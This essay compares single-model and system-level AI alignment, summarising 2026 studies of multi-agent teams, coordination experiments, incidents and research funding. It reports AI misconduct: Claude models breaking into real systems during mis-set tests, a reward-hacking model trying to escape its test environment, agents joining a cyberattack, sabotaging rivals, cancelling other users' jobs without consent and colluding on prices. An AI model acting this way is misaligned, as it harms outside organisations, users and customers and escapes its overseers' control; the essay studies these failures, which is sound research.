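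People without power face a different difficulty. A loyal adviser could tell a tenant in the landlords' town why her rent is $150 too high, but it couldn't find her a cheaper flat there unless other tenants' advisers joined it in bargaining. Critics of Greenblatt's proposals to give everyone an AI representative pointed out that ordinary people's representatives would face governments and companies with better models and far more of them. David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that competition creates a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly aligned. He also doubted that governments would let citizens have AI that could organise an effective protest.

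Greenblatt and Davidson therefore have a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose power, but a much weaker answer to the claim that most people would. Greenblatt accepted that a typical person should not find his argument reassuring. Both expect power could become highly concentrated, which many people would consider a failure of the system even if the AI obeyed its owners perfectly.

### Failures that both sides can cite

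Nobody has yet aligned a single model well enough to test these predictions. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned. The company thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if the models were misaligned in this way, but it still rated the overall risk as low.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.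 Its main finding is still concerning, because developers are working hard to make models more capable.

The year's incidents also show how much work remains. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases where Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. Its second search covered 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. So checking a model's conduct is already a very large job, though AI can do much of it.

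Supporters of single-model work can point to Anthropic's explanation of Claude's deviations. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), the company suspected that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to finish the task. It also found faults in more than 10% of its training environments, including some that rewarded cheating. After Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, the model behaved more dangerously in simulations than it had before, trying to escape its test environment and attack other systems. This is good evidence that better training can prevent some of these failures.

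Supporters of system-level work can cite the same events. One company's error exposed other organisations to harm, and Anthropic admitted it should not have relied on a single layer of isolation. Anthropic also called for governments and AI companies to coordinate the pace of development so that nobody competes by sacrificing safety. Some of its failures had little to do with a model's goals. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports an eleven-month lapse in the company's procedures.

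### What short timelines change

AI that speeds up AI research leaves less time to align either single models or whole sociotechnical systems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by July. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

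One reason to align single models first is that a developer can retrain a model in months, while laws and institutions take years to change. If the next few generations of models will help design their successors, aligning them is urgent, and the argument for delegating work to them fails if they can't be trusted.

But Christiano's reasons for starting early on alignment apply to cooperation too. Building a field takes time, and a company under competitive pressure has less time to ask its aligned AI for a better agreement, let alone persuade its rivals to sign one. This pressure already affects safety research. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could accelerate other AI developers.

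## Experiments on whether aligned models make aligned groups

The theory of delegation games shows that a group of aligned models need not itself be aligned. A developer who tests one model to save time therefore can't assume that a team of its copies will behave the same way. Whether a property of each part also holds for the group is a question of composition, and the theory gives little indication of how often alignment fails to carry over in practice. In 2026, researchers began to test this directly by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team running on the same model.

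### One consultant or a whole consultancy

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer tended to be harmful. Most of the team works at Anthropic. Ten tasks were to write a consulting proposal, each based on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a regional bank wants a larger market and higher profits. It is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender accused of pursuing those goals by discriminating between borrowers. The other two tasks were to build a news recommender, with data in which false articles tended to attract more views, and a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) on a limited budget.

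The consultancy was a group of agents who emailed one another and had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to imagine the discussion before writing its proposal. Another model then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for adherence to principles from Claude's constitution.

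With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations wrote better business plans than single agents but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Refusals explain part of the ethics gap, because a refusal gets a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. When a member of an organisation refused, its colleagues tended to stop emailing it and finish the proposal without it. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to help a social media company grow, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

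An automated grader may reward cautious wording, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller in the crowdworkers' ratings, but still large. Because the raters were crowdworkers, this shows agreement with ordinary moral judgement rather than with experts.

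The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their part without considering ethics. The second is that warnings didn't spread. Other agents ignored emails that raised concerns, then left the senders off later emails. In one run of the software task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without comment.

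Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies that varied in size, roles and lines of communication, and the ethics gap did not depend strongly on any of these.

### A newer model closed part of the gap

If the problem lay in Opus 4.1's own alignment, a better-aligned model should do better in a group, so the researchers repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5. The table shows how far organisations differed from single agents, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

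| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

The gap almost disappeared in two settings and did not change in the third. There, the newer model still raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by about 0.21, so a team running on Opus 4.5 scored higher than a single agent running on Opus 4.1. Someone who cares about the recommender's behavior rather than the gap would count that as progress from single-model alignment.

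Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two GPT models in the study showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble with basics such as sending emails in the right format. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), however, reports a large difference for a GPT model. GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of a set of hazardous tasks when it worked alone, but 61.2% when it took orders from a more permissive model. In the title of an earlier version of their paper, Shen and colleagues wrote that AI organisations "are" less aligned. They later changed this to "can be", which fits the evidence better.

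### Who checks the whole system?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it, using five Claude models. In their version of the sepsis task, one manager divided the work among eight programmers. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while sending everyone else home would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for the budget.

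Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 1 percentage point with Sonnet 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1, 35 with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. A gap of 59 points means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. On the news recommender, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So testing a single agent, or testing the team on a different task, doesn't reveal how a team will behave. The sepsis results also weaken the hope raised by Opus 4.5's results, since later models did much worse on a similar task, though the two studies organised their teams differently.

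The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. An agent that writes one part of a program may never run all of it, or may see it fail and leave the fix to someone else. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it.

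Srinivasan and colleagues then compared runs that were alike in these three respects to see how much of the single agent's advantage remained. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than a team. Controlling for testing reduced the advantage to 18.4 points, adding noticing harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts at a fix reduced it to 3.9. The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap, with the last step alone removing more than half of it. This suggests that the teams' failure to act on problems mattered more than their failure to notice them.

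The calculation shows only that the behaviours and the scores are correlated. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Experiments that changed the team give stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the change. The table compares several team arrangements with the ordinary team on the sepsis task.

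| Arrangement | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 | 62% |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change anyone's work. Before dividing up the tasks, the manager wrote the safety document, a statement of what the whole system had to achieve. Unlike the lead, the document seems to have worked by making every programmer more cautious, not by getting anyone to test the program. Only using both reliably brought teams into the range of single agents on all five models.

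Several plausible remedies failed. Review by a dedicated reviewer, the other programmers or the manager didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility nor requiring them to report concerns to the manager closed the gap.

The successful remedy also worked fairly well on other tasks. On the news recommender, the lead and the document together brought teams to within a few points of a single agent's score, except that Opus 4.6 teams stayed 8 points behind. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise the team's score above the single agent's.

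All this assumes that the single agent chose correctly. That seems fair when a missed case is fatal, but the teams were also told to control costs, and not which goal came first. The remedy needs a person or agent at the top who wants a safe result and can specify what it would be.

### A separate agent for each user

The teams in those experiments worked towards shared goals. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent has its own user, and the users want different things from the same limited resource. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings. Scientists share an overnight computing budget, programmers share a queue for adding their changes to a product before a deadline, patients share a clinic's calendar, and groups share a food order or a booking. In each setting, the researchers compared a single coordinator serving everyone with separate agents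 that could message one another.

| Setting and measure of success | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' queue: value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
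| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the food orders and bookings, one member of each group made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

The reasons differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. With food orders, agents acted before reading their messages. The special request had been delivered to the ordering agent in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had read it in only 47% to 67%.

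Opus 5's clinic agents did worse when they could message one another, succeeding 70% of the time, compared with 81% on the same cases when they couldn't. The clinic also kept shared notes on each patient, which may have given the agents enough information without the messages.

A group could also score high while its agents did things users would object to. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, because the agents were clearing space for other work.

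The remedies also varied by task. When groups of four or eight shared a computing budget, adding a team lead told to rank jobs by value made Claude teams outperform the coordinator. For food orders, putting a lead in charge of checkout barely helped. Of the failed Opus 5 cases, 47% succeeded when rerun with a lead, compared with 46% when rerun unchanged. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's agents from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, though the coordinator had worked without those instructions.

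These are strong results about coordination, since the researchers picked requests that a single agent could handle. They are less clearly about alignment, because an agent that orders dinner without reading its messages is careless rather than disloyal. The coordinator is also a poor model of what society could do, because rival companies won't usually hand their business to one agent. In cases where they would, outsiders might be harmed, as the landlords' tenants are.

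### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of a model tend to make the same choice when given the same information. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their part of a shared project the same name. Matching names do little harm, but this tendency matters when agents choose a resource that can't serve them all.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a small GPT model chose between two roads each day. The journey took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on the same road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average was 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would see the tip and might crowd that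 road, almost all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver who switched alone from the crowded road would have cut their journey from 95 minutes to 26, but the agents rarely switched, even over 100 rounds.

Groups of 20 people playing the same game averaged about 62 minutes after the same warning. Their differences seem to have helped, since some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If this happened on real roads, the people who relied on an agent would have the longer trips.

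The warning's effect varied by model, adding only about 3 minutes for Claude agents and 5 for Gemini agents. Letting the GPT model reason before choosing reduced its average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model that reasons by default, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

Good news can have a similar effect. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each have one job and one chance left to run it. Server A has just recovered from a fault and can handle six jobs, while server B can handle two. An outdated report still lists A as unavailable. After seeing a record of a successful job at A, four of the five models tested sent nearly every job there. Six jobs finished and B stood idle. Sending seven jobs to A and two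 to B would have finished eight.

The agents weren't sacrificing the group for their own users. If the other eight chose A, an agent had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job there and would certainly have finished it at B. But if all nine reasoned this way, they would all switch to B and only two jobs would finish. Identical agents need a way to make different choices. If each had picked A at random with a probability of 74%, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average, more than any of the five models achieved.

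Two of the models did better when each of the nine agents had a different random number in its prompt, with no explanation of what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25, and Gemini's rose from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents had the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A whatever the number.

The record of A's recovery was sometimes very useful. Without it, Sol had finished only 2.12 jobs. But in a version where A could handle only three jobs, GPT-6 Luna finished fewer jobs with the record (3.75) than without it (4.71). Better information can therefore make a group worse off, but usually only when there isn't enough room for everyone who acts on it.

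### More capable agents that cooperated less

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, similarly found that outcomes depended on scarcity. Seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that had room for between one and six of them. Agents that differed from one another and learned from experience overloaded it least when it had room for four or more, but did worse than agents that flipped a weighted coin when it had less room. When there was room for only one, the most sophisticated group overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, while agents that each had a one-in-seven chance of using it would overload it about 26% of the time.

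The comparison favours the coins, because Johnson weighted them so that average demand matched the available room. The models were also tiny and years old, but Johnson cites a companion experiment in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones at the same game.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents needed information from one another. All were told to maximise the group's revenue. They lost nothing by sharing information, so scarcity can't explain any failure to cooperate. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 79%. Across eight models, general capability did not predict success.

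To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated half of each exchange. When the system answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work, but when the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. The test doesn't separate the two causes perfectly, because o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17% in the version with automatic requests. Still, a small payment for sharing helped the models that withheld information, as one would expect if they were unwilling to share. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the results of models that struggled with the work itself.

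Some of these agents didn't follow a clear instruction to help the group. This is a failure of single-model alignment, though testing one agent alone would not have revealed it.

### Incidents outside planned experiments

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers the intrusion at Hugging Face and two other cases in which groups of agents took part in cyberattacks. Anderson concludes that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. In the Hugging Face case, some agents justified continuing by noting that others were doing the same.

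The evidence about causes is weak because OpenAI had turned off monitoring for those tests and used models that refuse less often, and the agents that joined in had probably already started to misbehave. The case shows that agents can encourage one another in misconduct, but not that a group will corrupt agents that would have behaved well alone. Anderson also cites a theoretical result that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that doesn't.

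### What better models and better structure each achieved

Some groups did much better simply because they ran on a newer model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They didn't know about one another at first, and soon began to sabotage each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the conflicts ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, and the agents often undid the damage and asked a person to decide. This is encouraging, though Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

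Mythos 5 also did best in a test of pooling information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were each known to only one member. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so dividing the information reduced accuracy even in the best groups.

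The evidence that structure matters comes from experiments that kept the model the same and changed something around it. The safety lead, the rule about reading messages before checkout and the different random numbers all improved results. So did some of the governance graphs and written rules in the experiments on institutional design. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups of agents that shared a resource did best and survived longest under a policy they had chosen by election.

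*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes much further and argues that the pattern of interaction matters more than the alignment of the models. It reports that changing only the order in which agents speak can change the outcome dramatically. But the claim that interaction matters more than alignment is too strong in general, because replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly removed the ethics gap in consulting, while rearranging 90 consultancies barely affected it. In practice, a team can also make both kinds of improvement, by using a better model and having a safety lead.

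How a group behaves also depends on what people ask its agents to do, since a perfectly obedient model would follow either selfish or cooperative instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), large groups managed a shared resource well when the agents were told to pursue the common good. When most agents had selfish instructions, Claude and GPT groups did worse as they grew.

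A group can also succeed for reasons that won't last. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and a target of 120 for their common fund. If they missed it, they risked losing whatever they had kept. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of 20 whenever there was any risk. This left each agent with about 20 units, but at a 10% risk, they would have kept 36 each on average if none had contributed. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. The agents cooperated out of habit rather than in response to the situation, and their equal shares left no margin for error. If five agents contributed 20 and one contributed 18, the group missed its target.

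### Would perfectly aligned agents have failed?

None of these experiments used perfectly aligned agents, because none exist. A supporter of single-model alignment can reasonably say that a well-aligned programmer would test the whole program, and that a well-aligned assistant would read its messages before ordering dinner. On this view, the studies found faults in individual models that appear only when models interact, and better training will remove them. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 supports this view, but the large gaps on the sepsis task with later models count against it.

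Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks because agents that act outside them can also do harm. The programmers who ignored a fault in someone else's work were partly doing what they had been trained to do. A developer who wanted to loosen this restraint would have to decide when an agent should step outside its role, which depends on who else is on the team and what authority they have. This training would still change individual models, but developers couldn't specify or test it without considering the group.

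The experiments so far indicate that current alignment training does not reliably carry over to groups, so anyone who deploys a team of agents should test the team as a whole. The evidence comes mostly from Claude models and from researchers with ties to Anthropic, who have published results unfavourable to the company's products. It covers teams of up to a few dozen agents in settings that the researchers built. No study observed a real company, market or state, and whether such simulations reveal much about society is a separate problem.

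The experiments also mostly leave out people outside the group. The teams' choices could have harmed sepsis patients and newsreaders, but the operator had made protecting them one of the goals. The tenants are more like the customers in a pricing game that Anthropic describes. Three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. A safety lead working for the sellers would have had no instruction to stop them from coordinating prices.

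## How much money and attention system-level research gets, and why

Before the experiments of 2026, few alignment researchers studied how models behave together, and even fewer studied the institutions around them. Exact numbers are hard to give because economists, lawyers and political scientists work on many of the same problems without calling them alignment.

### Papers and people

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual survey of the field, sorts about 800 links to papers and blog posts by research agenda. It is the first edition with a section on agendas that start from many agents or people instead of one model. That section, *Multi-agent first*, lists six agendas.

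| Agenda | What it would do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning what? | Align institutions, markets, cultures and groups of people and AI, as well as single agents | 13 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict how groups of agents behave, using game theory | 12 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Build tests and audits for groups of agents | 12 |
| Aligned to who? | Take account of the many values and cultures people have | 9 |
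| Aligning to context | Fit AI to a role, such as adviser, in good human practices | 8 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Derive AI's values from ideal civic deliberation | 8 |

The survey lists 62 papers under the six agendas, about 8% of its roughly 770 entries across all agendas, compared with 202 under agendas on interpretability. Some of the 62 are only loosely about whole systems, since a developer could fit a single model to the role of adviser. The agenda "Aligning what?" comes closest to covering system-level alignment as a whole, and it has less than 2% of the entries.

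*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* estimates that "Aligning what?", its category for system-level research, has the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers, compared with more than 500 for "iterative alignment", which means improving a model by training it on its outputs. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 500 are the teams at AI companies that train models to be useful as well as safe. Other single-model agendas are much smaller. The survey estimates 10 to 50 people for removing dangerous knowledge from models and 2 to 20 for "weak-to-strong generalization", which means using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

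These are rough guesses, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. They also provide little information about academics who work on a subject part-time. One paper listed under "Aligning what?" has 14 authors, more than the agenda's estimated full-time staff.

Leading AI companies once published even less on the subject. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 were about reverse-engineering models, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety.

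The true figure was probably above zero. Delaney and colleagues gave each paper a single category and searched partly by words in the title, so they missed work such as Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between agents. Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) that the data also missed about half the output of the company's interpretability team. A low count in 2024 also didn't mean that a subject would stay neglected. The companies had no papers on "control", which tries to get safe work out of models that may be misaligned, but a year later the Arb Research survey listed 22 from the whole field.

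A newer count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. They accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026, and a language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The model assigned each safety paper one topic. Interpretability had 657 papers and alignment training had 457, while multi-agent safety had 45, or just under 2%. Policy and governance had 26, but researchers in those subjects rarely publish at machine-learning conferences.

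### What funders have paid for

The clearest case of system-level funding is the joint call of June 2026, which offers up to $10 million for research on interacting agents. Google DeepMind announced it with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind lists four priorities:

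- realistic environments for testing groups of agents
- the study of how such groups gain abilities or become unstable
- secure systems for agents' identities, reputations and commitments
- ways to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do together

Grants last one or two years. The smaller ones go up to $300,000 and the larger ones up to $1 million, so the full sum would pay for ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026, but no list seems to have appeared by early December.

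The UK's Alignment Project has more than three times as much money. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had over £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The department describes the aim as getting advanced AI to act reliably as people intend, which is single-model alignment. But Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the funded projects span economics and game theory as well as cryptography and computer science, so some of the money may support work on groups and institutions. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA back both the Alignment Project and the joint call, so they evidently don't see the two kinds of research as competing.

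Other funders have supported research on how AI affects society. In May 2024, the British government announced up to £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety", the study of the settings where people use AI. In January 2026, Schmidt Sciences gave economists over $3 million for 19 studies of AI and jobs, according to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026). The researchers will follow loan officers at East African banks, job seekers in Sierra Leone and American drivers who compete with autonomous taxis, among others. None of the studies has "alignment" in its name, but they could help test the argument about gradual disempowerment by showing whether people are losing economic influence as it predicts.

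The table compares these programmes with three that mainly concern the behaviour of individual AI systems. It converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

| Programme | Approximate sum | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Joint multi-agent call | Up to $10 million | Interacting agents |
| British systemic safety grants | Up to $11 million | The settings where people use AI |
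| Schmidt Sciences' studies of jobs | $3 million | AI's effects on workers |
| Alignment Project | $36 million | Getting AI to act as intended |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $40 million | Mostly the behaviour of single models |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $79 million | Mathematical proof that an AI system is safe |

System-level research gets $10 million of about $180 million, or 6%, if only the joint call is counted. Adding the systemic safety grants and the studies of jobs brings the total to $24 million, or 13%. If a quarter of the Alignment Project's money also went to system-level questions, the share would rise to about 18%.

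These percentages describe six programmes from different years, not the whole field. ARIA also runs the Scaling Trust programme, on technology that lets agents make secure contracts with one another. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists it alongside Safeguarded AI. The table leaves it out because ARIA is helping to pay for the joint call, and the two budgets may overlap.

Spending by AI companies could exceed all of this. Arb Research reports that Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, excluding most computing costs for its Gemini models. The company does not list safety research separately in that figure, but 1% of it would be £13 million, more than the entire joint call. According to the survey, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five leading companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

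### The same problems under other names

Any total for system-level research depends on what researchers call their work. Arb Research leaves policy, resilience and indirect risks out of its count, and Delaney and colleagues leave out systemic safety. A lawyer studying who should pay when two companies' AI agents cause an accident is working on a central problem of system-level alignment, but would appear in neither count.

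Studies also label the same work differently. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI governance research" for technical and applied work on safety and reliability, which most alignment researchers would call safety research. It takes part of its data from Delaney and colleagues, so the same paper can count as "safety" in one study and "governance" in the other.

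Staff numbers depend just as much on the definition. By a rough estimate, 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If only a tenth of the 500 worked on markets, institutions or international agreements, that would be 50 people, at least five times the estimate for "Aligning what?". Economists and political scientists outside the safety field would add many more. System-level problems are therefore less neglected than the narrow counts suggest, though few of these people may be designing and testing remedies for groups of AI agents.

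### Six explanations and what they predict

People who think system-level research gets too little support explain the shortfall in several ways. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about where such research will appear and when it will grow.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Companies fund what improves their products | Research on groups grows once companies sell groups of agents, but not where a remedy would cut profits |
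| Nobody owns a system-level failure | Companies study their own teams of agents and leave failures between companies to others |
| Early funders feared takeover by a single AI | Safety researchers without ties to those funders do much more system-level work |
| Results are hard to measure and publish | Research gathers around simulations that produce a score |
| The work crosses disciplines | A lot of it exists outside the alignment field |
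| Funders think it is less tractable | Money goes first to narrow technical problems |

### Products and blame

Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons for a company to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. Human feedback offers all three to some degree. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful and less likely to offend users. It was the subject of 39% of the companies' papers.

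The timing of the 2026 shift fits the product explanation well. Google DeepMind expects millions of agents from different organisations to interact soon. Anthropic studied teams of agents as such teams were becoming part of ordinary work. Critch forecast in 2020 that commercial demand would end the neglect of multi-agent learning.

Usefulness only partly explains what companies study. Interpretability has done less than human feedback to improve products, but accounted for nearly a quarter of the companies' papers. Delaney and colleagues also noted that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but left the founders' values out of their analysis because it was unclear how these affected the choice of research. Companies also don't limit their research to what could increase their profits. For example, Anthropic published the experiment in which its agents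 agreed on minimum prices at customers' expense.

The second explanation is that harm involving several companies' agents is hard to blame on any one company. If a single model gives dangerous advice, the public and the courts know which company made it, but when agents from several companies interact and cause harm, each company can blame the others. Delaney and colleagues thought this made companies less worried about their reputations and made effective regulation harder to write. They therefore did not expect companies to become much more interested in multi-agent safety, although they recognised the value of agents that cooperate well.

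When several companies would share the losses from a failure, each also has a reason to wait for the others to fund research that prevents it. Suppose an accident between the agents of five companies would cost each company $3 million, and research costing $10 million would prevent it. The research would save $15 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $2 million and come out $1 million ahead. But any one company would do better still if the other four paid $2.5 million each, because it would avoid the $3 million loss without paying anything.

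The research of 2026 mostly follows the pattern this explanation predicts. Researchers with ties to Anthropic ran the experiments on consultancies and teams of programmers, in which the agents worked for a single organisation. In the best-known incident, the intrusion at Hugging Face, all the agents belonged to OpenAI. Anderson draws on a talk in which OpenAI itself described how the agents shared ways to break into systems. By contrast, the joint call covers agents that belong to different people and companies, and five organisations announced it.

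The rules of the call reflect the same view. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves, and it doesn't let for-profit companies lead projects. These rules are good evidence that the funders believe the explanation, but weaker evidence that it is true, because they exclude research that companies would probably do anyway.

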